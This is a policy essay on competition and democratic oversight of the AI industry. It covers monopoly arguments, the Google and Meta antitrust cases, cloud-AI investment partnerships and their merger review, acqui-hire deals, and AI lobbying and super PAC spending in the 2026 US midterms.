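Railways are the classic example of a natural monopoly, because a second track between the same two towns is mostly waste. Some legal scholars, including Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, argue that AI may be similar, since a model is very expensive to train and cheap to use. They also expect a popular chatbot to collect more data from its users, which improves the model and attracts more users. They would consider regulating prices or creating a public alternative before the industry consolidates.

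Goldstein and Salib reply that the cost of training is small relative to the market. They compare a training cost of perhaps $1 billion, plus about $5 billion to run the models, with OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion. These figures show that the market is big enough to pay for duplicate training, but not that two developers are as cheap as one, because the second must also pay to train its own models.

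Goldstein and Salib's better argument is that a rival can imitate the leader for much less money if it accepts slightly worse performance, because a model's performance improves very slowly as computing power increases. If performance rose with the tenth root of computing power, for example, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would reach 79% of its performance. Goldstein and Salib also cite an estimate that better training methods halve the cost of reaching a given level of performance every eight months. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. About two years later, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a better model for just over $5 million, though that figure excludes the cost of the research behind it.

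They also doubt that user data will entrench the leading companies. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems whose answers software can check. Engineers can build those problems without a billion users.

So far, imitators have stayed close behind the leading AI companies. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) estimates that the best freely downloadable model, which is Chinese, is about three months behind the best commercial models, and that the best American downloadable model is about six months behind. But Anthropic's sales suggest that many customers think the newest model is worth paying for, even when near-equivalents are free. Anthropic still made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, whereas a monopolist would normally be expected to make a profit.

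If market power did appear, Goldstein and Salib would do nothing about it for now, because the hope of monopoly profits encourages companies to invest in better models. The OECD worries more about waiting, since an industry is hard to break up once it has consolidated.

Goldstein and Salib disagree with the OECD less than it seems. They deliberately leave out chips and cloud computing, where the OECD finds the most concentration, and the OECD accepts that the market for models is competitive. The important question is how long that competition can last if developers rent their computing power from a few companies that also sell models and, in some cases, own stakes in those developers.

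### United States v. Google

The best test of antitrust against a dominant technology company is the US government's case against Google over its search engine. The Justice Department and 11 states sued in October 2020, and another 38 states and territories brought a similar case two months later.

Google paid browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers to make its search engine the default. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022, according to *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026). Half of all searches in the United States went through these defaults. Rivals therefore got fewer searches, had less data to improve with, and stayed small. Google's share of searches rose from 80% in 2009 to 89.2% in 2020.

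Judge Mehta ruled against Google in August 2024, finding that it had monopoly power over general search and over the text adverts beside search results, but not over search advertising as a whole. Google's contracts were exclusive in practice and had "froze[n]" the market for more than ten years. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) notes that exclusive contracts are not automatically illegal, even for a monopolist. The governments won because they proved that Google's contracts had harmed competition, and Google could not show benefits that justified them.

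Winning the case was easier than getting the remedies they wanted.

| What the governments asked for | What the judge decided |
|---|---|
| Sale of the Chrome browser | Refused |
| Sale of the Android operating system if other remedies failed | Refused |
| A ban on nearly all payments for default placement | Refused, but the contracts can't be exclusive or last more than a year |
| Sharing of search and advertising data with rivals | Granted for some search data, refused for advertising data |
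| Access for rivals to Google's search results and adverts | Granted, largely on ordinary commercial terms |
| A right for websites to keep their content out of Google's AI training | Refused |
| Advance notice of certain investments | Refused |
| A judgment lasting up to ten years | Six years |

Judge Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome partly because Google had not used it to break the law, and partly because lawful conduct, such as running a very good search engine, had also kept Google dominant. A ban on Google's payments would have hurt the companies that receive them, including browser makers such as Mozilla that depend on the money, and might have raised phone prices.

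#### How the ruling reaches AI

The first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, which no witness had done at Google's 2023 trial. The governments argued that Google could use its power over search to dominate AI as well, and the judge agreed that the remedies had to prevent this. Google may not make exclusive deals for its Gemini app or require phone makers to install Gemini in order to get Google's app store. AI companies such as OpenAI can also apply for the search data Google must share.

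Google objected that chatbots were not part of either monopolised market. The judge replied that a remedy can cover a new technology if it does a similar job and might help to restore competition. A second *Memorandum Opinion* from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, dated 5 December 2025, limited this coverage to AI products whose main functions include answering general questions, which would probably exclude an image generator.

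The case also changed Google's behaviour before the judge ordered anything. Weeks before the remedies hearing, Google wrote to three Android partners and waived contract terms that had limited their freedom to install rival AI assistants. Google probably would not have done this so soon if no hearing had been scheduled.

The governments suing Google initially proposed that it sell any interests in rival AI companies (Brennan, 2025, *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI*). By the hearing, they asked only for notice of some investments.

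#### Seventeen years

Google already had 80% of searches in 2009, but the remedies did not take effect until 3 February 2026, more than five years after the complaint. In the meantime, ChatGPT appeared and gained more than 100 million daily users. Google did not have to share its data as soon as the remedies took effect. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reported in May that the committee overseeing the remedies had not yet settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or which companies qualified.

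Both sides have appealed. Google wants the court of appeals to overturn the finding that it broke the law, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The governments want to keep that finding but stop the payments for default placement. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026. A decision is therefore unlikely before 2027.

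By the deterrence formula, this is a weak threat. The judgment includes no fine, and Google keeps what it earned from the contracts over more than a decade. *F* is mostly the business Google loses from now on, while *G* is large enough that Google paid Apple $20 billion in one year. Private claimants can sue for three times their losses, which may cost Google more than the judgment does.

Vaheesan, whose employer filed briefs supporting the government, complains that the judges left Google with the tools it had used to break the law. He also cites a second case, over the software that places adverts on websites. Another judge found in 2025 that Google had broken the law in that case, but declined in September 2026 to break up the business. The Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* concludes instead that AI was challenging Google's business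 faster than a court could.

Evidence at the hearing showed that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, and an Apple executive thought chatbots were the likely cause. But the judge found that chatbots were not close to replacing search engines and that Google still had no true competitor. He declined to order some remedies, betting that AI would have much of the same effect. If he was wrong, the governments will have spent more than five years obtaining a remedy that leaves Google about as dominant as before.

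### Meta and WhatsApp

The FTC did worse against Meta. It sued in December 2020, arguing that Meta had kept a monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. It defined the market as "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family. Under that definition, Meta's main competitors were Snapchat and a tiny app called MeWe.

Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in the FTC's antitrust case in November 2025. Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, looking at posts from friends. They mostly watched videos, as they did on TikTok and YouTube, and when one app was unavailable, users moved to the others. Boasberg found that Meta no longer had a monopoly once TikTok was counted as part of the market. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

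In the FTC's case against Meta, Judge James Boasberg required proof that the company had a monopoly at the time of the ruling, regardless of its power when it bought Instagram and WhatsApp. Social networks changed a great deal during the five-year case. AI changes faster, so the market a government describes in its complaint against an AI company could easily disappear before the trial.

European authorities have tried to act earlier. In October 2025, Meta changed WhatsApp's terms to ban companies whose main product is an AI assistant from offering it through WhatsApp's business tools. The ban would apply to existing services from January 2026 and would leave Meta's own assistant without serious competition inside the app. Meta said that chatbots strained a system it had not designed for them, and that people could still get them elsewhere.

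Italy's competition authority was already investigating how Meta had added its assistant to WhatsApp. In December 2025 it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in Italy while the case continued. The European Commission opened an investigation that month covering the rest of the European Economic Area, and told Meta in February 2026 that it intended to order a similar suspension. In March, Meta offered to let rival assistants back onto WhatsApp in Europe for a year, for a fee. By then, neither authority had reached a final decision on whether Meta had broken the law.

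A high enough fee can shut out a small rival as effectively as a ban, so the offer didn't resolve much. But Italy acted about two months after Meta announced its terms, whereas the first remedies against Google's contracts came after more than a decade. Temporary orders also carry a risk, since Meta would have opened its system needlessly if it eventually won. That risk seems reasonable in a market where a year's exclusion could put a new company out of business.

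### Does competition make AI less safe?

The discussion so far assumes that more competition is good. Many people who worry about AI safety aren't sure that it is, because companies that compete on speed may skip precautions.

Suppose two developers would each earn $5 billion from their next models if they released them at the same time. If only one skips two months of testing, it gets to market first and takes $1 billion of the other's earnings. Each is better off skipping the tests, whatever the other does. But if both skip them, neither gains customers from the other, and the public gets two badly tested models.

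Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this kind of race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Adding teams could make a disaster more likely. Less obviously, teams took more risks when they knew how capable their rivals were, which suggests a possible drawback of laws that make developers publish such information. This is only a model, but Anthropic and OpenAI both took competitors into account when they loosened their safety policies.

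Competition can reward safety when customers bear the harm. A hospital will suffer if its chatbot gives bad advice, and it can switch to a safer supplier. The danger that competition will reward carelessness is greatest when the harm falls on people who aren't customers. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), a study of vehicle inspections in New York State, found that garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars on their emissions tests, because drivers wanted to pass and other people breathed the fumes. A chatbot that helps its user build a weapon also endangers people other than the customer.

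A monopoly would not necessarily be safer. A single American developer would still race against Chinese ones. It could also become complacent and careless, and a government that depended on it would find it harder to punish the company. Regulators also learn a lot by comparing companies. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face hack led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found similar break-ins.

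A safety rule that applies to every developer deals with the problem more directly than a monopoly would. If the law in the example required both companies to test for two months, neither would lose the $1 billion, and they could still compete on price and quality.

### Can rivals agree to slow down?

Without such a law, the two developers could promise each other to run the tests. But Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to delay a product can look much like such an agreement.

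Safety is not a general excuse for restricting competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that had banned engineers from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" and refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful.

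There are good reasons to be suspicious of safety agreements between AI companies. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research agreement to delay equipment that would reduce smog. The carmakers settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean exhaust fumes better than the law required. An agreement to release only safe models could likewise become an agreement that no company has to make its models safer than the others', or a way to keep newcomers out.

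The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to:

- Sharing a newly discovered danger, such as a way to make models ignore their safeguards, carries little risk as long as they don't also share prices or release plans.
- A common safety test is usually lawful if any developer can use it and nobody has to boycott those who fail.
- An agreement to release nothing above a certain level of ability until a given date is much riskier, because it limits what customers can buy.

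Companies may be more cautious about working with competitors than the law requires. Individuals can go to prison in serious price-fixing cases, and in December 2024 the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them at the time. Politics can add to the uncertainty. In 2019 the Justice Department investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California to meet stricter emissions limits than the federal government wanted, and it dropped the investigation some months later.

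Developers can also use antitrust law as a convenient excuse for not slowing down. The law has never stopped a developer from testing its own models longer or pausing on its own. It becomes an obstacle when a company will pause only if its rivals do too. Even announcing that condition publicly carries some risk, since an authority might read it as an invitation to collude.

Governments can remove most of this risk without weakening antitrust generally. The Justice Department already lets companies describe a planned agreement and ask whether it would sue. In 2015, Congress wrote a narrow antitrust exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. It could write a similar one for AI that covers information about dangerous abilities and failed safeguards but excludes prices. If companies agree to a pause, it would be safer for a public body to set the conditions and the end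 date, because the companies would otherwise decide among themselves when their customers may have a better product.

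## Merger review and deals built outside it

Antitrust authorities can also stop a company from buying a competitor. That is much simpler than undoing the purchase years later, which the FTC tried to do with Meta.

But merger law applies only to deals that count as mergers. Since 2019 the largest technology companies have invested tens of billions of dollars in AI developers, mostly through deals that were not acquisitions.

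### What triggers a review

A typical merger review has four steps:

1. The deal meets a legal trigger. The buyer acquires shares, assets, control or influence of a kind the law covers, and the deal or the companies are large enough.
2. The companies notify the authority.
3. They wait while the authority examines the likely effect on competition. In the United States the first wait is usually 30 days, and the agencies can extend it by demanding more documents.
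4. The authority clears the deal, accepts changes to it or tries to block it. The European Commission can prohibit a merger itself, while the American agencies have to go to court.

The trigger for merger review varies from place to place. In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 makes companies report large purchases of voting shares or assets. The European Union reviews deals in which one company gains lasting control of another and the companies have enough turnover. British law also covers deals that give a company "material influence", the ability to affect another company's commercial policy without controlling it. Companies don't have to notify the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) of a deal in Britain, but the CMA can open a case itself, normally up to four months after a completed deal becomes public.

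Suppose a cloud company wants the benefits of owning a model developer worth $5 billion. If it buys the developer, it must report the purchase in the United States and wait before completing it. It could instead invest $2 billion in return for non-voting shares and a promise that the developer will rent the cloud company's computers. The American reporting rules count voting shares, so this deal may not need a report. Or it could leave the developer in existence but hire most of its staff and pay for a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Employees aren't assets under the reporting rules, and neither, normally, is a non-exclusive licence.

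An unreported deal can still be illegal, and the American agencies can challenge it even after it is complete, but they lose the waiting period before it closes. Unreported deals are common. Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft completed 616 between 2010 and 2019, according to an earlier FTC study cited in the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Most were small, but 94 were above the size threshold and went unreported for some other reason.

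### What the cloud companies got for their money

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about three partnerships. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand written answers from companies without accusing them of anything. A year later its staff published their findings and these figures, which came from company statements and the press.

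| Partnership | Investment | Developer's commitment to buy cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, before any commitment tied to the last $4 billion of investment |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

On these figures, Anthropic promised to spend more with Google than Google had invested in it. FTC staff call this pattern "circular spending" because much of the investment returns to the cloud company as revenue. The arrangement also limits the investor's risk. One cloud company noted internally that if its partner ran out of money, it could rent the computers the partner had been using to another customer or use them itself.

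The contracts gave the cloud companies much more than a financial return. The FTC had to protect trade secrets, so the study often doesn't reveal which company had which right. At least one cloud company had each of these:

- advance notice of important decisions at the developer
- a guarantee that the developer would not release a new model elsewhere before putting it on the partner's cloud
- the outputs of the developer's models, which the cloud company planned to use to train its own
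- weekly data on the developer's revenue

In return, the developers got scarce computing power, at discounts sometimes much larger than advertised. They also got engineering help and access to the cloud companies' business customers.

The most worrying evidence about competition comes from a meeting at one cloud company, where executives agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when they had already invested in a developer. If an investment replaces the investor's own model, customers have one fewer competing model to choose from. But another document describes a partnership as a "bridge" until the cloud company's own model was competitive, and all three cloud companies build their own models.

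FTC staff did not decide whether any partnership had broken the law or harmed competition. They did not define a market, and they gathered evidence only from the five companies. They warned that cloud companies might keep scarce chips for their partners, that developers might find it too costly to change provider, and that these companies might use what they learned to compete with the developers. Two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented in part (2025), and Ferguson became the agency's chairman within days.

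The study therefore met the information condition but had no sanction attached. It also required a special order to five companies to obtain facts that an ordinary merger filing might have supplied in advance. In *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies*, the economist Cristina Caffarra (2024) argues that lawyers deliberately kept the deals to minority stakes without formal control. She would make companies disclose all such partnerships regularly. If one turned out to be a "merger in all but name", the authority could require the companies to deal fairly with their partner's rivals.

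### Four decisions in Britain

The CMA had the best chance of reviewing these deals because UK merger law covers influence as well as control. It decided four cases between September 2024 and March 2025.

| Deal | Jurisdiction? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | Yes | Microsoft had acquired part of a business, and the two had over 25% of British chatbot use. The CMA then cleared the deal. |
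| Amazon and Anthropic | No | Anthropic's British turnover and the companies' combined share of supply were too small |
| Alphabet and Anthropic | No | Google had no material influence over Anthropic |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | No | Microsoft had material influence, but the deadline to review it had passed, and it had not gained control since |

The OpenAI case shows how a partnership can escape review at every stage. In *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the CMA concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since first investing $1 billion in 2019, and Microsoft accepted this. But in 2019 OpenAI sold nothing in Britain, and the CMA saw no reason to investigate. The CMA decided that Microsoft's further $10 billion investment in 2023 had not changed its influence, so there was no new merger to review. By then the time limit for reviewing the original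 investment had long expired.

The CMA could therefore act only if Microsoft had moved from influencing OpenAI to controlling it. That looked possible in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Within days, Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and would take any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow him. Most of the staff threatened to go, and Altman got his job back. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither influence nor control. It later gave examples of how Microsoft had used its position over five critical inputs, but the published decision omits those examples.

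In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity but kept a right of first refusal, and exclusivity for some services. Six weeks later the CMA concluded that Microsoft did not control OpenAI, citing in particular OpenAI's reduced dependence on Microsoft for computing. The law firm Macfarlanes suggests that the companies may have changed their terms partly in response to the inquiry. If so, the CMA helped loosen a partnership it had no power to review. But OpenAI also wanted more computing power, and that alone may explain the change.

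The CMA had asked for comments on the partnership in December 2023. Its case timetable (2023) shows that it formally launched the inquiry on 4 March 2025 and announced the decision the next day. The Law Society of Ireland's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft's AI deal* reports that the campaign group Foxglove said the authority had been "defanged", at a time when the government wanted regulators to help the economy grow. The CMA warned that it had not found the partnership free of competition concerns.

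The Anthropic cases were simpler. Amazon had the right to be consulted on significant business issues and to hear of any proposed takeover in time to make a counteroffer. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* found that Anthropic's British turnover did not exceed £70 million and that the companies did not reach a 25% share of anything they supplied, so the case ended without a decision on whether Amazon's rights amounted to influence. In the Google case, the CMA did decide the question of influence and found none, Silicon UK reports in *CMA Halts Google Anthropic Investigation*. The turnover test would also have been a problem in that case, according to the East Anglian Daily Times.

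Turnover is a poor measure of a young AI developer, which may be worth billions before it sells much. Since January 2025, British merger law has also covered deals in which one company has at least a 33% share of supply and £350 million in British turnover, and the other does some business in the country. Amazon is one of Britain's two largest cloud providers, so the CMA could probably now consider whether Amazon influences Anthropic. But in March 2025 the government promised to make the tests for influence and share of supply more predictable, which could narrow them.

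### How Microsoft hired Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in 2022 to build a "personal AI". Its chatbot, Pi, came out in May 2023. Microsoft had invested in the company and lent it money. In March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and several colleagues. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) describes a deal with five parts:

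- Microsoft offered jobs to all of Inflection's employees, and nearly all accepted.
- It paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology.
- It paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring.
- It enlarged Inflection's line of credit and removed restrictions on how Inflection could spend the money.
- It agreed to lend some of its new employees back to Inflection for a while as technical support.

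The CMA kept the sums confidential, but the press reported a total of about $650 million. That is more than five times the $119.5 million threshold at which US law generally required buyers to report purchases of shares or assets that year.

Microsoft argued that it had acquired only "bare assets", the ingredients of a business rather than the business itself. Each employee had decided individually to resign and take a new job, and no offer depended on how many others accepted. The licence only protected the new employees from lawsuits when they used what they knew. Inflection still owned Pi and could license its technology to anybody. Microsoft already had a chatbot and said it didn't want another.

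The CMA used a test from a Supreme Court case about a ferry company, SeaFrance. The test asks whether the buyer got more than it could have by hiring people and buying equipment separately on the open market. The CMA thought Microsoft had, because it gained a team with shared know-how, existing projects and established ways of working that could continue developing consumer AI almost at once. AI products go out of date so quickly that the people who develop them are the core of the business. The payment to waive legal claims also weakened Microsoft's argument that the hires were separate individual decisions, because Microsoft made the waiver agreement a condition of the job offers.

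The CMA's reasoning is convincing. Inflection kept its name, product and intellectual property, but had to borrow its former employees to get through the transition. In August 2024, Inflection limited free use of Pi to save computing power.

The CMA also had to show that the deal was large enough to review. Inflection's turnover was too low, so the authority counted visits to chatbot websites in Britain in February 2024. Microsoft and Inflection together had between 60% and 70% of visits, with Inflection contributing less than five percentage points. Most of Microsoft's share came from ChatGPT, which the CMA treated as Microsoft's product because of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. That influence helped to give the CMA jurisdiction over the Inflection deal, although the CMA had been too late to review the influence itself.

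It then cleared the deal. Pi had few users and had failed to keep the ones it gained. Competitors did not see its main selling point, emotional intelligence, as much of a threat, and they could copy its features if customers came to want them.

Seven EU governments asked the Commission to review the Inflection deal. They withdrew their requests after a September 2024 ruling by the EU's highest court in a case about a cancer-testing company. The court held that governments can't refer a merger to the Commission if they have no power to review it themselves. Germany's competition authority agreed with the CMA that hiring a team could count as a merger, but found that Inflection had done too little business in Germany.

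### Later deals, and Groq

Other companies soon made similar deals. Amazon hired the leaders of Adept in June 2024, and Google hired the founders of Character.AI that August. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, in non-voting shares, and hired its chief executive. Scale prepared training data for several of Meta's competitors, and some of them reduced their business with it soon afterwards. A month later Google paid a reported $2.4 billion to license the technology of Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, and hire its leaders. Cognition bought the rest of Windsurf within days.

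Nvidia's deal with Groq raises a harder question than the Inflection deal did. Groq designs chips for running AI models, a market in which Nvidia is by far the largest supplier. On 24 December 2025, Groq announced that Nvidia had taken a non-exclusive licence to its technology and that its founder, its president and other staff would join Nvidia. It said it would continue as an independent company with a new chief executive. CNBC reported a price of about $20 billion, nearly three times investors' valuation of the whole company three months earlier.

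Pi was a struggling product in a crowded market, but Groq was one of the few companies with a working alternative to Nvidia's chips. A price that far above Groq's last valuation is what we would expect if Nvidia benefited partly from removing a future competitor, though Nvidia may simply have valued the engineers and designs that highly. Groq may license its designs to others, but those designs will be worth less without the people who know how to improve them.

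American authorities reportedly looked into the Inflection, Adept and Character.AI deals, but none of those inquiries had led to a public challenge by the end of 2025. In January 2026 Ferguson told Bloomberg that the FTC would examine whether companies were using such deals to avoid review. The FTC doesn't need a new law to do this, because the reporting rules require it to ignore any device meant to avoid a filing and look at the substance of the deal.

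The penalty is the weak point, because a company that fails to file can be fined only about $53,000 a day, or roughly $19 million for a whole year. That *F* in the deterrence formula is about a thousandth of the reported price of the Groq deal. The agencies can also ask a court to undo a merger, which would normally be a much bigger threat. But although a court can cancel a licence, it can't order engineers to go back to their old employer.

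Microsoft had a good point about the labour market. People should be free to change jobs, even in groups, and an AI engineer shouldn't need an antitrust authority's permission to follow a manager. A narrow reporting rule could respect that by applying only when a company hires most of a competitor's technical staff and also pays the competitor or its investors. Ordinary recruiting would not trigger the rule, because it involves no payment to the company losing staff.

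### Did the money create rivals?

Amazon defended its investment in Anthropic as "helping to spur entry and competition in generative AI", as quoted in The Independent's *Competition regulator clears Amazon's partnership with AI firm Anthropic*. The argument is worth taking seriously, because training the best models costs billions of dollars, and in 2019 few investors would have spent that much on a research laboratory with nothing to sell. If the cloud companies had stayed out, Google might have faced much weaker competition.

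The defence looks stronger now than it did when the CMA was deciding its cases. OpenAI and Anthropic both compete with Google to build the best model, and their products compete with their investors' products. Anthropic has not relied on Amazon and Google for capital since its share sale. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft was left with about 27% of the company and lost its right of first refusal to supply its computing. Blocking these investments at the start would probably have made the market for models less competitive.

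But these are the two developers for which the arrangement worked best. Microsoft also invested in Inflection and gave it a line of credit, and Inflection's team now works for Microsoft. The defence also justifies the investments, but not every term attached to them. Anthropic and OpenAI needed computing power, but it is harder to see why competition required a cloud company to see its partner's weekly revenue or train its own models on the partner's outputs. A merger authority could have allowed the investments on condition that the companies dropped such terms.

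The developers are also less independent in their computing supply than in their ownership. As part of its restructuring, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. Anthropic has also made large commitments, and it gets computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell models that compete with Anthropic's.

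## Legislatures, elections and industry lobbying

Legislatures can rewrite the merger laws that missed most of these deals. They can also create regulators, set fines and make companies hand over documents. In a democracy they are supposed to use these powers roughly as voters want, which would give some say over AI companies even to people who have never been their customers.

Democratic oversight works as a chain of four links:

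1. Voters hold a view about AI companies.
2. Elections turn on that view, or politicians fear they might.
3. Legislators write the view into law, or investigate the companies.
4. Agencies carry the law out.

If each of the four links held seven times in ten, independently of the others, public opinion would pass through all of them about a quarter of the time. In practice the links depend on each other, and companies can put pressure on any of them. The fourth has already failed in New York City, where the department in charge of the hiring law barely looked for violations.

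### What voters think

In late September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, asked 2,140 American adults about the speed of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% answered "too fast", including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. About 27% answered "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

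Questions like this can push people who have no real opinion into giving one. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey that also let people say they were not sure. Sixteen per cent did, but 63% still said "too quickly". Only 19% were content with the current pace, and 2% wanted AI to go faster. The surveys were seven months apart, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a majority really does think AI is advancing too quickly and that support for the current pace is weaker than the AP-NORC figures imply.

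The question doesn't mention any cost of slowing down, such as losing ground to China, or ask why people want a slower pace. A truck driver who fears for his job and a parent worried about chatbots can both answer "too fast" while wanting different laws. A legislator could also cite AP-NORC's polling in support of almost any bill. About eight in ten adults said the government should make it a high priority to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

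Voters also don't clearly favor either party on AI. In the same poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. A Fox News poll found that 63% of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly.

### Does the view move votes?

Before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, hardly anyone named AI as their most important issue. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a *New York Times*/Siena poll that let respondents name any issue. Less than 0.5% named AI, which put it joint 19th, while the economy came first with 22%. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% called AI the country's most important problem. But when NBC's exit poll asked specifically about AI and data centres, 56% of voters called them a crucial or major factor in their vote, according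 to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups that spend money on AI politics.

Both results can be right, because the first kind of question allows only one answer while the second lets a voter call ten things a major factor. Someone angry about an electricity bill would answer "the economy" to the first and might well say yes to the second, since many people blame data centres for higher bills. The 56% is therefore poor evidence that voters were thinking about how companies test their models.

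A small group of committed voters can still decide a close race. Suppose 3% of voters choose mainly on AI, and they favour the stricter candidate by two to one instead of splitting evenly. That candidate gains one percentage point on the opponent, which changes the result only in a race closer than that. Brad Carson, who leads a network of groups that want stronger AI rules, made a similar argument before the election. Hashim and colleagues compare such voters with those who care most about guns or abortion.

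Voters had a more direct say on data centres, through 41 local ballot measures in ten states. The side opposing development won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped construction (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between how Democratic and Republican areas voted.

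These measures skip the second and third links, since nobody has to guess what the voters meant or persuade a legislature to act. They also put pressure on companies. Hashim (2026) reports in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Goldman Sachs warned investors after the election that short-term bans could affect about 45% of planned American data-centre capacity. But a town can vote only on whether a data centre is built, not on what a company trains there, and the company may build in another town.

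### What the campaign money bought

Most of the campaign money came through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Gage counts $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs, of which groups favouring light regulation spent $27.9 million and groups wanting stricter rules spent $44.4 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, uses a different tracker and gives a total of $79 million.

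| Network | Main funders | Aim | Results in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Light regulation, and one national law in place of state laws | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
| Public First | Anthropic, which gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm | Binding rules for frontier developers | Its Democrats won, and most of its Republicans lost |
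| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Making the AI industry's money a liability for candidates | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

The midterm results don't clearly show that voters punished the industry's allies. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) comes close to saying they did, because 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by then were "AI boosters" on the magazine's own scorecard. That figure means little without the share of boosters among the Republicans who kept their seats. Democrats also flipped more than 40 House seats that night, and Gage warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the national swing.

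Public First backed candidates from both parties with the same general aim, which allows a rough comparison. If its money or message had been decisive, its Republicans should have done about as well as its Democrats. Nearly all the Republicans lost, so party seems to have mattered much more.

Win rates can also overstate a group's influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't* (White, 2026) examines a cryptocurrency network that boasted of a 92% success rate. The network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only ten of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. Backing near-certain winners earns a group some gratitude and a high win rate, but it doesn't change who sits in Congress.

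The most expensive election contest over AI was a Democratic congressional primary in New York City in June. One candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. Stan reports that the pro-industry group Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and favored regulation.

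Beating Bores may still have deterred other legislators. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the spending as an attempt to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. In terms of the deterrence formula, *F* is the loss of a seat and *p* is the chance that a well-funded group can cause it. A super PAC doesn't have to spend much if legislators believe that it could. Hashim expects them to fear the industry less after November, which seems right. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, won a seat in Congress with Public First's support.

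Voters can't always see who is paying for election campaigns. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an investigation by the Intercept, which found that the super PAC's network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

Anthropic favours AI regulation, but it was also helping to elect the people who will write its rules, just as OpenAI's president was. Its $40 million equals about five hours of its revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic may sincerely want stronger rules, as much of the public does, but it could still prefer rules that it already meets and its rivals don't. Officials who depend on Anthropic's money to win elections are also less independent judges of the company.

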